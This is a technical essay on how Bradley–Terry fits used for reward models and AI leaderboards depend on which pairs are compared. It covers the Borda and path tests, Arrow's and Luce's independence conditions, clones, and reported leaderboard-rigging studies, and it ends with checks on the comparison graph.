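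$$dr = H^{+}(\mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{e}_j)\,(p_{ij} - \sigma_{ij})\,dw,$$

where

$$H = \sum_{k<l} w_{kl}\,\sigma_{kl}(1-\sigma_{kl})\,(\mathbf{e}_k - \mathbf{e}_l)(\mathbf{e}_k - \mathbf{e}_l)^{\top}.$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It is also a graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how strongly each pair of nodes in a network is connected; here the strength of a pair is $w\sigma(1-\sigma)$. $H$ has no ordinary inverse, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so the formula uses the pseudoinverse $H^{+}$, which ignores that direction. (The weights no longer sum to 1 after the change, but multiplying all of them by a constant doesn't affect the fit.)

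The factor $p_{ij} - \sigma_{ij}$ is the model's error on the pair. If the model already predicts a pair correctly, comparing that pair more often does not change the scores, whatever the sample size.

The rest of the formula can be read as a resistor network. Each compared pair is a resistor with conductance $w\sigma(1-\sigma)$. If a current of $(p_{ij} - \sigma_{ij})\,dw$ enters at $i$ and leaves at $j$, the resulting voltages are the changes in the scores. When $i$ beats $j$ more often than the model predicts, extra comparisons of the two raise $i$'s score relative to every other candidate's or leave it unchanged, and lower $j$'s or leave it unchanged, because every voltage in the network lies between those at $i$ and $j$. The fitted probability for the pair always moves toward the true one.

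In the running example with equal weights, adding 0.01 of weight to A–B raises A relative to B by 0.011. Adding the same amount to A–C lowers A relative to B by 0.005, and adding it to B–C lowers A relative to B by 0.006, so comparing C more often with either A or B raises B relative to A. The three effects sum to zero because adding the same weight to three equally weighted pairs leaves their proportions unchanged.

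The formula is accurate only for small changes in weight. Extrapolated from equal weights, it predicts a tie after adding 0.27 to the weight of A–B, but the tie actually requires adding 0.67. Each further increase in weight has less effect because the error on the pair shrinks and because the pair's larger weight makes its score difference harder to move.

The pseudoinverse also determines sampling error. In *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data*, Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024) study comparisons with a numerical outcome, such as a margin of victory. They show that the covariance matrix of the least-squares scores is the variance of a single outcome times the pseudoinverse of the comparison graph's Laplacian. They also find that, for a fixed total number of comparisons, the scores are least precise when the graph is a single chain and most precise when it contains every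 pair. Scores from a poorly connected graph are therefore noisy, and they also change a lot when the mix of pairs changes. Collecting more data in the same proportions reduces the noise but not the sensitivity to the mix.

### When both candidates come from the same distribution

Reward-model developers often generate both responses in a pair from the same language model. This is product sampling: the two candidates are independent draws from one distribution $q$, so $w_{ij}$ is proportional to $q_i q_j$. The matched-wins equation for candidate $i$ then has a factor $q_i$ in every term. Dividing it out leaves

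$$\sum_j q_j\,p_{ij} = \sum_j q_j\,\sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The left side is the Borda score of $i$, the probability that an annotator prefers $i$ to an opponent drawn from $q$. If the opponent is $i$ itself, it counts as half a win on both sides of the equation. The fitted model therefore matches every candidate's average win probability against $q$, even if it is wrong about individual pairs.

Munos and colleagues use this identity to prove that scores depend on the sampling distribution whenever the model is wrong. They show in Theorem 2 that if the probability fitted under a distribution $\pi$ (the $q$ above) differs from the true one for some pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, then some other distribution covering the same responses gives different scores.

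The proof halves the probability of every response except $y'$ and gives the freed probability to $y'$, so $y$ is compared with $y'$ more often. The new average win probability of $y$ is half its old average plus half its probability of beating $y'$. The old scores give the correct value for the old average but the wrong probability of beating $y'$, so they give the wrong value for the new average. The identity requires the fitted scores to match that average, so the scores have to change.

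This argument shows only that the difference between $y$ and *some* response changes, whereas the theorem is about the difference between $y$ and $y'$. A different choice of distribution proves the stronger statement. If nearly all draws are of $y$ or $y'$, then nearly all informative comparisons are between those two, and the matched-wins equation forces their fitted probability close to the true one. The original fit had this probability wrong, so the difference between $y$ and $y'$ changes.

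The theorem guarantees a change in the scores but not in their order. For the order, look again at the right side of the identity. As a function of $r_i$, with the other scores held at their fitted values, it is

$$f(t) = \sum_j q_j\,\sigma(t - r_j),$$

evaluated at $t = r_i$. The same function $f$ applies to every candidate, and it always increases with $t$. A candidate with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score. Under product sampling, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the ranking by Borda score under $q$.

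Halpern and colleagues trace the result through scattered earlier work. Zermelo had the identity, but assumed the model was correct. Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated it for reward models trained on human feedback. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove it again for players in a game. They study the Elo system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Under stable conditions and with small enough adjustments, the ratings approach the maximum likelihood fit.

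A candidate's Borda score can differ from its raw win rate. Suppose the collector draws each member of a pair with probability 0.1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C, and discards pairs that repeat a candidate. A then meets mostly B and wins 56% of its comparisons, while B meets A and C equally often and wins 68%. The fit still puts A above B by 0.06, because it corrects for the difference in opponents. Against a common distribution of opponents, A's Borda score is 0.550 and B's is 0.535.

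### A test by opponent

The difference between two candidates' Borda scores is

$$\sum_k q_k\,(p_{ik} - p_{jk}),$$

with $p_{ii} = p_{jj} = 1/2$. Only the $q_k$ belong to the collector. If $i$ does at least as well as $j$ against every opponent $k$, no term is negative, and $i$ cannot fall below $j$ under any choice of $q$. If $i$ does worse than $j$ against even one opponent, the collector can put $j$ first by drawing that opponent often enough. So $i$ stays above $j$ under every product sampling exactly when it does at least as well against every opponent and the two records are not identical. The opponents include $i$ and $j$ themselves, which means that $i$ must not lose their direct contest.

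For the 100 annotators, let $q_C$ be the probability of drawing C. A does 5 points better than B against A and against B, and 30 points worse against C, so its advantage is

$$0.05(1 - q_C) - 0.30\,q_C = 0.05 - 0.35\,q_C.$$

A leads only while C's share of the draws is below 1/7, however the rest is split between A and B. This agrees with the threshold of three, since drawing A and B with probability 3/7 each and C with probability 1/7 compares A with B three times as often as it compares either one with C. A share of 1/7 is small for one of three candidates. Adding C to the set raises its share from zero, and passing 1/7 reverses the order of A and B, so adding a candidate can reverse the order of two others.

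C itself does worse than A, and worse than B, against all three opponents. It comes last under every product sampling.

If every pair of candidates passes the test in the order given by a single ranking, the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Tang and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry fit then recovers the true ranking under uniform matchmaking. The argument above extends this result to any product sampling that gives every candidate some chance of being drawn. This guarantee is useful because strong stochastic transitivity is a much weaker requirement than additive log-odds.

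### Arbitrary weights and the test by path

Many datasets do not come from product sampling. Tang and colleagues fitted scores to half of the games in each of several datasets, then measured the correlation between opponents' scores in the other half. It was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.40 in online chess and 0.37 in votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). If opponents were drawn independently from one distribution, the correlation would be about zero. Strong candidates therefore met other strong candidates more often than they would by chance, and the Borda theorem doesn't cover such data.

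For arbitrary weights, we can get a test by turning maximum likelihood into a least-squares problem. Let $\lambda_{ij} = \ln(p_{ij}/p_{ji})$ be the true log-odds of a pair. The error in probability on that pair is a difference between two points on the logistic curve, so it equals the difference in log-odds times the average slope of the curve between them:

$$p_{ij} - \sigma_{ij} = m_{ij}\,\big(\lambda_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\big).$$

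The slope $m_{ij}$ is always positive, since the logistic curve always rises. Substituting this into the matched-wins equation gives

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,m_{ij}\,\big(\lambda_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\big) = 0 \qquad \text{for every } i.$$

These equations define a least-squares fit to the log-odds with weights $w_{ij} m_{ij}$ in place of $w_{ij}$. Maximum likelihood scores are therefore least-squares scores for a different set of positive weights. We can't compute the fit this way, because the slopes depend on the scores, but positive weights are enough for the test.

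Least-squares scores can be described using spanning trees, which are sets of compared pairs that connect all the candidates without forming a loop. Each tree has one set of scores that fits its own pairs exactly, and in it the difference between $i$ and $j$ is the sum of the log-odds along the only path between them. Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, prove that when all compared pairs have equal weight, the least-squares scores are the plain average of the scores from all spanning trees, even if some pairs are missing. They name unequal weights as a natural extension and note that these correspond to unequal resistances in the equivalent electric circuit.

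The weighted version follows from a standard determinant identity, the Cauchy–Binet formula. Each tree $T$ now counts in proportion to the product of the weights on its pairs:

$$r_i - r_j = \frac{\sum_T c_T\,\Lambda_T(i,j)}{\sum_T c_T}, \qquad c_T = \prod_{(k,l)\in T} w_{kl}\,m_{kl},$$

where $\Lambda_T(i,j)$ is the sum of the log-odds along the path from $i$ to $j$ in $T$.

With three candidates there are three trees, each leaving out one pair. Two of them contain the pair A–B and put A ahead by its direct log-odds of 0.20. The third connects A and B only through C and gives 0.41 − 2.20 = −1.79. The unweighted average of the three values is −0.46, which is the least-squares result for equal weights. For maximum likelihood, the slopes are 0.25 for A–B, 0.22 for A–C and 0.13 for B–C. The trees that contain B–C therefore get less weight, and the weighted average is −0.29, which is the maximum-likelihood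 result.

All the $c_T$ are positive, so a fitted difference always lies within the range of the path sums. **If the log-odds sum to a positive number along every path from $i$ to $j$, then $i$ stays above $j$ under every weighting of the compared pairs.** This remains true if some pairs are dropped, as long as the comparison graph stays connected.

Conversely, if the sum along some path is negative, the collector can extend that path to a spanning tree and put nearly all the weight on the tree's pairs. The fitted scores are then close to the tree's own scores, which rank $j$ above $i$.

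For the 100 annotators, the paths give the full range of differences that any weights could produce.

| Difference | Direct path | Path through the third candidate | Can the order change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 0.20 | −1.79 | yes |
| A minus C | 0.41 | 2.40 | no |
| B minus C | 2.20 | 0.21 | no |

C ranks last whatever the weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights, so any choice that separates them favours one of them. Even with the most extreme weights, A's score can't be more than 0.20 above B's or more than 1.79 below it.

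The same kind of bound holds for weighted least squares in general. *Equivalence and invariance of the chi and Hoffman constants of a matrix* (Peña, Vera and Zuluaga, 2019) describes this result, whose core several researchers proved independently. There is a finite limit, the same for all positive weights, on how much the solution can magnify the data. This limit equals the largest magnification among exact solutions to subsets with as many equations as unknowns. For scores with one candidate fixed at zero, those subsets are the spanning trees.

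When every pair has been compared, the test by path includes every condition in the test by opponent, because a path from $i$ through $k$ to $j$ has a positive sum exactly when $i$ does better than $j$ against $k$. Allowing arbitrary weights adds conditions on longer paths. With three candidates there are no longer paths, so the two tests agree, except possibly when there are exact ties. With four or more, a candidate can do better than another against every opponent and still have a negative sum along a path with two or more intermediate stops.

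There are 16 paths between two given candidates out of five, and 109,601 out of ten. One negative path, often a short one, is enough to show that an order depends on the weights. Showing that an order is safe takes more work, but there is a shortcut for small sets. Suppose that all pairs have been compared and that the log-odds around any triangle sum to at most $\delta$ in absolute value. Each stop on a path can then shift its sum by at most $\delta$ from the direct log-odds. A path among $n$ candidates has at most $n - 2$ stops, so direct log-odds above $(n-2)\delta$ are safe. With five candidates and a $\delta$ of 0.2, a 65% majority is enough. With 100 candidates, the bound is too loose to be very useful.

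### A chain that reverses two players

Tang and colleagues give an example in which the fitted ranking is wrong even though strong stochastic transitivity holds. The true ranking of their five players is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Player 1 beats every other player 99% of the time. Players 2 and 3 each beat player 5 99% of the time, but player 4 beats player 5 only 51% of the time. Player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time and player 4 70% of the time, and player 3 beats player 4 60% of the time.

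Player 2 does at least as well as player 3 against every opponent, so it would rank higher under any product sampling. But in the example only four pairs ever play, so the matchmaking isn't product sampling. These pairs play equally often and form a chain: 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 4 with 5, and 5 with 3. With unlimited data, the scores are as follows.

| Player | Fitted score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.48 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
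| 3 | 4.60 |
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 |

Players 2 and 3 have swapped places, and by a wide margin. The only path between them in the chain runs from 2 through 4 and 5 to 3, and its log-odds are 0.85 + 0.04 − 4.60 = −3.71. The fitted model therefore predicts that player 3 beats player 2 in 98% of games, when it actually wins 40%. This happens because player 5 is nearly even with player 4 but loses to player 3 almost every time. Beating this weak opponent raises player 3's score, but player 2 gets no similar increase because the chain doesn't compare it with player 5.

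No one could detect the problem from the data, because a chain has no loops and the model therefore fits perfectly. The sensitivity formula gives zero for every pair that played, so changing the weights within the chain has no effect, and the result depends entirely on which pairs the organiser left out.

Confidence intervals don't help either. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games from this population and resampled them 100 times with replacement, following the procedure Chatbot Arena used for its intervals. The middle 90% of the resampled scores ran from 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and from 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. These intervals are far apart, but they put the players in the wrong order. Resampling shows how much the scores would vary if the organiser collected the same mix of pairs again, which would reproduce the reversal.

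If players 2 and 3, the missing pair, play each other as often as each of the other four pairs, player 3's lead over player 2 falls from 3.71 to 0.04. Player 2 moves ahead once they meet about 13% more often than that.

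## How adding or removing a candidate reverses the order of two others

When the 100 annotators compare only A and B, A scores 0.20 higher than B, which is the log-odds of its 55% majority. If they also compare A and B each with C, and all three pairs come up equally often, B scores 0.29 higher than A, even though no annotator has changed their preference between A and B.

This problem is usually called a failure of "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The phrase has several meanings, and writers on preference learning often state one but give an example of another.

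### Arrow's condition

The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced his version in 1950, for rules that combine individual rankings into a collective one. The voters and the candidates are fixed, and the rule receives one ranking from each voter. Write $a \succ_i b$ if voter $i$ ranks $a$ above $b$, and $a \succ b$ if the collective ranking does. Now take a second list of rankings from the same voters, marked with a prime. Arrow's condition is that

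$$\text{if } \; a \succ_i b \iff a \succ_i' b \; \text{ for every voter } i, \quad \text{then} \quad a \succ b \iff a \succ' b.$$

If each voter keeps the same order of $a$ and $b$, the collective order of $a$ and $b$ must stay the same, even if voters change how they rank every other candidate.

A Bradley–Terry fit becomes a rule of this kind once the sampling weights are fixed, because the rankings then determine the preference probabilities, the scores and the order. This rule violates the condition. Suppose the weights stay equal and the 40 annotators who rank B, C, A switch to C, B, A. They all still prefer B to A, and the only preference probability that changes is that of B over C, which falls from 0.90 to 0.50. B's wins per round of three comparisons fall from 1.35 to 0.95, while A's stay at 1.15, so A returns to first place with a score lead of 0.27. A would also return to first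 place if only 21 of the 40 switched.

This gives three different ways to reverse A and B without changing anyone's preference between them.

| Change | What stays fixed | A's lead before | A's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators compare A with B five times as often as each other pair | All opinions, all candidates | −0.29 | 0.07 |
| 40 annotators move C above B | Weights, candidates, everyone's order of A and B | −0.29 | 0.27 |
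| The collector removes C | Everyone's order of A and B | −0.29 | 0.20 |

Only the change of opinion about C directly tests Arrow's condition. A rule in his framework takes only complete rankings as input, so it has no sampling weights to reflect how often people compared each pair. A fit whose weights vary between datasets is therefore a different rule, in Arrow's sense, for each set of weights, and his condition doesn't restrict how those rules relate to each other.

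The condition as stated also does not cover removing a candidate, because the set of candidates is fixed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) states Arrow's condition formally but describes it in words as independence from the presence or absence of a third option. In its example, three of five people prefer blue to red, so blue wins when those are the only colours. When green is added, those three rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Red now has 7 pairwise wins to blue's 6, so a Bradley–Terry fit with equal weights puts red first.

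Removing C from a Bradley–Terry fit affects the scores of A and B exactly as moving C to the bottom of every annotator's ranking would. If every annotator ranked C last, C would lose all its comparisons, its score would fall without limit, and A and B would get the scores they have when C is absent. Moving C to the bottom doesn't change any annotator's order of A and B, so if removing C reverses the order of their scores, the fit violates Arrow's condition. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which treats the tasks in a benchmark as voters, notes the same implication for leaderboards in general.

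The converse also holds. Suppose two lists of rankings contain the same preferences between A and B but lead to opposite fitted orders of the two. With all other candidates removed, both lists must give the same fitted order, so the removal reverses A and B for one of the lists. Someone with the data can remove a candidate and refit the model but cannot make 40 annotators change their preferences.

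### Which newcomers change the order

Before candidate $k$ is added, the weighted residuals of each existing candidate $i$ sum to zero. Adding $k$ contributes one more residual, $w_{ik}(p_{ik} - \sigma_{ik})$, to each sum. The existing scores stay the same only if every added residual is zero. Adding $k$ therefore leaves the existing score differences unchanged exactly when a single score for $k$ reproduces all its results against the existing candidates.

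C fails this test by a wide margin. A leads B by 0.20 and 60% of annotators prefer A to C, so C would pass only if 55% preferred B to C, but 90% do. A newcomer that annotators compare with only one existing candidate always passes, because its score can be set to match that one result. A newcomer can therefore reverse the order of existing candidates only if annotators compare it with at least two of them.

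Under product sampling, where the order follows the Borda scores, we can also calculate how much exposure a newcomer needs. Let $d$ be the lead of $i$ over $j$ in Borda score before $k$ arrives, and suppose $k$ takes its share of the draws from the others in proportion. The order of $i$ and $j$ reverses when

$$\frac{q_k}{1 - q_k} > \frac{d}{p_{jk} - p_{ik}},$$

provided $j$ does better than $i$ against $k$. In the running example, this gives the same threshold as before, 1/7 of the draws for C.

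### Luce's choice axiom

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition in 1959 that has the same name as Arrow's but a different subject. It describes how people choose from a set of options. Let $P(x \mid S)$ be the probability that someone picks $x$ from the set $S$. Luce's axiom is that the ratio

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)}$$

is the same for every set $S$ that contains both $x$ and $y$. If people pick coffee twice as often as tea when offered only those two, they must also pick coffee twice as often as tea when juice is available.

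The standard model with this property gives each option the probability

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{r_k}}.$$

The ratio of the probabilities of choosing $i$ and $j$ from $S$ is $e^{r_i - r_j}$, whatever else $S$ contains. If $S$ contains only $i$ and $j$, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The model therefore satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives in Luce's sense, but the procedure that fits it to pooled opinions violates Arrow's condition of the same name. Both statements appear in the literature, and they don't conflict.

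The fit can violate Arrow's condition only when the pooled preferences violate Luce's axiom. If they satisfied the axiom, their log-odds would be additive, the fit would be exact, and the order of A and B would match the majority preference between them, regardless of what anyone thought of C.

The assumption that Luce's axiom holds does more direct harm when annotators choose among three or more responses at once. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with guesses at a person's favourite pet. Half of people like dogs and half like cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half of the choices. Adding the synonym "feline" should split the cat lovers' choices and leave "dog" at one half. But a model that satisfies Luce's axiom and gives all three words equal scores predicts that "dog" falls to one third.

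Reward learning infers scores from choices, so the error runs in the opposite direction. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and each query contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The two popular responses split their supporters and get 30% of the choices each, while the unpopular one gets 40%. The fitted model then scores the unpopular kind higher by $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$. If each query had contained one response of each kind, the model would have scored the popular kind higher by $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.41$.

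This problem is worse when the language model is already better. Xu and colleagues derive a threshold for when the reward model has one score for each kind and the language model writes the responses to a query independently. If 80% of its responses are of the popular kind and each query has four responses, the fit gives the unpopular kind the higher score unless more than 66% of annotators prefer the popular one. With two responses per query, the threshold is always 50%.

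Another test used a real reward model and a single factual question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones, and a simulated annotator chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each training query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50% and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This happened because the 70% was divided among three GPT-4 answers, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, less often than the GPT-3.5 answer at 30%.

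Comparing responses two at a time avoids this failure in a standard reward model, but not in some methods that use the language model's probability of writing a response as its score. Xu and colleagues consider ten interchangeable responses that 60% of annotators prefer and 100 interchangeable ones that 40% prefer. To match the pairwise preferences, each popular response must be 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. But there are ten times as many unpopular ones, so the language model produces a popular response only 13% of the time.

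### Copies of a candidate

A clone is a candidate identical or nearly identical to one already present. Adding a clone provides almost no new information about what people want, so it is an especially clear case in which the order of the other candidates should not change.

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 66% prefer B to C. A beats both of the others. When all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks candidates by their summed win rates, so A also comes first, with 1.15 to B's 1.11. If an identical copy of C is added and all six pairs are compared equally often, B comes first, because A's sum is 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.75 and B's is 0.45 + 0.66 + 0.66 = 1.77.

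| Copies of C | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.12 |
| 10 | −0.18 |
| Limit as copies increase | −0.26 |

A gains 0.10 on B from their direct comparison and loses 0.06 for each copy of C, so two copies are enough to put B ahead. With many copies, the direct comparison has little effect, and the scores of A and B mostly reflect how well each does against C.

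Adding copies of B itself can also reverse the order of A and B. In the example of the 100 annotators, B leads with equal weights, but each added copy of B lowers B relative to A, because A wins 55% of its comparisons with the copy and B wins only 50%. After five extra copies, A is ahead.

In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding or removing clones never changes the winner, except possibly to replace it with one of its own clones. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this idea to reward learning, where exact duplicates are rare and all the scores matter. They represent each response as a point in space, such as a text embedding, and assume that annotators value nearby responses similarly. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every set of responses and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$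 such that adding a new response $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of an existing response $x$ changes no existing score by more than $\delta$ and leaves the scores of $x$ and $x'$ at most $\delta$ apart. The definition assumes that the observed win rates equal the true preference probabilities, which separates the effect of the clone from sampling noise.

Under the standard Bradley–Terry fit, adding or removing a candidate can reverse the order of two others. The proof uses a version of the fit that counts all pairs equally and adds a small penalty on large scores, so it ranks candidates by average win rate. It gives a single counterexample with three groups of annotators, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, with strengths in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1.

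| Response | Strength, group 1 (40%) | Strength, group 2 (30%) | Strength, group 3 (30%) | Summed win rate | Summed win rate after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

(These totals count half a win for each response against itself.) Adding an exact copy of c moves b from second place to first, so at least one score must change by some fixed amount. The distance between c and its copy is zero, which is smaller than any $\varepsilon$, so no $\varepsilon$ can satisfy the definition for a $\delta$ below that amount. The pooled majorities in this example form a cycle, but the example with A, B and C shows that clones can change the winner without a cycle.

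Merging duplicates before fitting would solve the problem only when they are exact. For near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others.

They also illustrate the effect with text. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave its highest average score to descriptions that emphasised romance. After they added near-copies of some descriptions, descriptions that emphasised art had the highest average score. They built this dataset to show the problem, and they say it does not indicate how common near-copies are in practice. But there is some reason to expect them. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many paraphrases of a few underlying answers, so the number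 of versions of each answer partly reflects how the responses were generated.

### How much this moves a leaderboard

The best direct evidence comes from *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which refitted Bradley–Terry scores to about 100,000 public LMArena votes on 55 models. It removed one family of models at a time and compared the ranking of the remaining models with their relative order in the full fit. Including a family could shift another model by one to four places. For 42% of models, there was a single other model whose inclusion improved their rank by at least one place. Including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the most votes, moved six models up by one to three places.

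Removing a model also removes thousands of votes, which would reshuffle closely ranked models even if the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model. Fleisig and colleagues therefore compared removing a model with removing the same number of random votes. They found that for 38% of models, including or excluding a single other model had a larger effect than random removal. I would treat the 38% as rough, because they used only five random trials for each comparison, which is few for estimating how far chance alone can move a model.

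Adding copies of existing models had larger effects. Each model was tested with ten added copies of the existing model found to help it most, along with copies of that model's votes. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th. Models just below a cluster of close competitors moved most easily, since a small change in score takes them past several others.

Developers can also gain by submitting copies of their own model, even when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), Hays, Li and colleagues simulated votes from a Bradley–Terry model, using Arena's published scores as the true scores. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. Each copy gets its own noisy score, and the simulation counted only the best-ranked copy, so adding a clone gives the developer another chance at a high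 rank. More votes per model would shrink this advantage, but they would not change the ranking of A and B in the example with copies of C, which already assumes unlimited data.

### What the fit does guarantee

The fit fails Arrow's condition, but it doesn't respond to opinions arbitrarily. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) test maximum likelihood against four other conditions from voting theory, for a broad class of models that includes Bradley–Terry. The fit satisfies Pareto efficiency and monotonicity but fails pairwise majority consistency and separability.

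**Pareto efficiency** is meant to preserve unanimous preferences. The theorem uses a version based on raw counts. If $a$ beat $b$ more often than it lost to $b$, and $a$ had more wins and fewer losses than $b$ against every other candidate, then $a$ must score at least as high as $b$. The theorem doesn't require equal numbers of comparisons, but its premise is hard to meet when they are very unequal.

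With unequal weights, the fit can reverse a preference that everyone shares. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank four candidates in the orders KLNM, MKLN and NMKL, from best to worst. All of them rank K above L. But if they compare only K with M, M with N, and N with L, only a third prefer the first candidate in each pair. Each of the three steps from K to L therefore adds $\ln 2$ to the score, and L ends up 2.08 above K. The model then predicts that only 11% of annotators prefer K to L. L stays ahead as long as annotators compare K with L less than a third as often as they compare each of the other three pairs. The theorem does not apply here because the annotators never compared K with N, so K could not have more wins against N than L had.

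Sharing parameters between responses creates another exception. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features can rank a response above one that every annotator prefers to it, even if the model is trained on every annotator's choice for every pair.

**Monotonicity** requires that adding wins for $a$ over $b$, with all other counts unchanged, never lowers $a$ or raises $b$ relative to any candidate. The fit satisfies this however unequal the counts are. Noothigattu and colleagues consider what happens when one annotator comes to value $a$ more highly, which changes the results of several pairs at once. They argue that $a$ then gains on every other candidate, assuming that each annotator makes many comparisons, spread evenly across pairs.

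Monotonicity also caused the violation of Arrow's condition. When 40 annotators moved C above B, B lost wins to C, so B had to fall relative to every candidate, including A. If a method counts losses to C against B's overall score, those losses will sometimes determine whether B ranks above A.

**Pairwise majority consistency** requires the fit to follow the majorities whenever they form a consistent ranking. The fit to the 100 annotators' preferences violates this requirement. For three candidates, Noothigattu and colleagues sampled majorities uniformly at random between 50% and 100% and found that Bradley–Terry failed in 16.6% of cases. With equal weights, the exact figure is one in six, because the fitted order matches the order of the win totals. Real preferences are not uniformly distributed, so this isn't an estimate of the failure rate in practice.

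**Separability** requires that if $a$ scores above $c$ in each of two datasets, $a$ also scores above $c$ in the merged data. Suppose $a$ beats $c$ by 6 to 4 in both datasets. In the first, $c$ also beats $b$ by 100 to 1, and in the second, $b$ also beats $a$ by 100 to 1. Bradley–Terry ranks $a$ above $c$ in each dataset, but in the merged data it ranks $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ third. This failure depends on unequal sampling. If every pair is compared equally often within each dataset, the Bradley–Terry order follows the win totals. These totals add when the datasets are merged, so a candidate ahead of another in both datasets stays ahead.

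### Is the third candidate really irrelevant?

Arrow proved that nearly every rule fails his condition, as Bradley–Terry does. His theorem covers rules for at least three candidates that accept any list of individual rankings, always return a collective ranking, and put $a$ above $b$ whenever every voter does. The only such rules that satisfy his condition are dictatorships, in which the collective ranking always follows one particular voter's strict preferences.

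Comparing each pair by majority vote does satisfy the condition. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* makes this point about benchmarks, where the majority between two models depends only on their results on each task and not on which other models are present. However, the majorities may form a cycle, and then they don't give a ranking. A method that always gives a ranking must sometimes let the order of two candidates depend on a third.

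That dependence can also be useful, because where people place a third candidate may show how strongly they feel about the other two. Of the 45 annotators who prefer B to A, 40 place C between them, compared with only 10 of the 55 who prefer A to B. If a candidate in between suggests a wider gap, B's supporters care more about the difference than A's do, and putting B first is a defensible compromise. When the 40 switch to ranking them C, B, A, this evidence disappears, and A's return to first place looks reasonable. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly describe the failure of majority consistency as a trade-off in which respecting a strong preference on one pair may override a majority on another.

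Procaccia and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons between A and B alone do not determine the average strength of preference between them. For example, annotators may choose B 67% of the time because everyone prefers it at odds of 2 to 1, or because half of them almost always choose B and the other half prefer A at odds of 2 to 1. The average score difference is modest in the first population and can be arbitrarily large in the second. Under Arrow's condition, the ranking of A and B can depend only on how each voter orders the two, so any rule that responds to strength of preference violates it.

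I find this defence persuasive for opinions, although a candidate's position between two others is a crude measure of strength. It depends on which third candidate was available, and the fit counts the same evidence again for every copy of that candidate.

The defence based on Arrow's theorem does not apply to the sampling weights. The theorem concerns what a rule must do when opinions change, and how often a collector happened to compare A with B reflects neither anyone's opinion nor its strength. A fit with fixed, equal weights still violates Arrow's condition, but it gives the same ranking whenever the same annotators hold the same opinions about the same candidates. If chance sets the weights, the ranking can change even when all of these stay the same, and no impossibility theorem makes that unavoidable.

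## Testing whether the choice of pairs matters in a given dataset

The examples so far took the preference probabilities as known. A real dataset contains only votes, so two candidates can swap ranks because of noise, misfit, or both. Four checks help to distinguish these causes, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work. As a test case, suppose a site collects 7,000 votes from a large population that divides in the same proportions as the 100 annotators, with 5,000 votes on A against B and 1,000 on each pair involving C. Maximum likelihood then scores A about 0.07 higher than B.

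### Start with the comparison graph

The comparisons in a dataset can be drawn as a graph, with an edge for each compared pair labeled with its number of votes. *The Bradley–Terry condition is L1-testable* proves that if this graph is a tree, some scores fit perfectly whatever the true preferences are, so a good fit is no evidence for the Bradley–Terry model.

Only loops can reveal misfit. A connected graph has

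$$K = \text{compared pairs} - \text{candidates} + 1$$

independent loops. A leaderboard of 100 models with 110 compared pairs has only 11 of them. It also helps to look for bridges, meaning pairs whose removal would split the graph in two. A bridge lies on no loop, so its fitted probability always equals the observed share of votes. Every score difference between the two sides depends on that one pair, and nothing in the data can contradict it.

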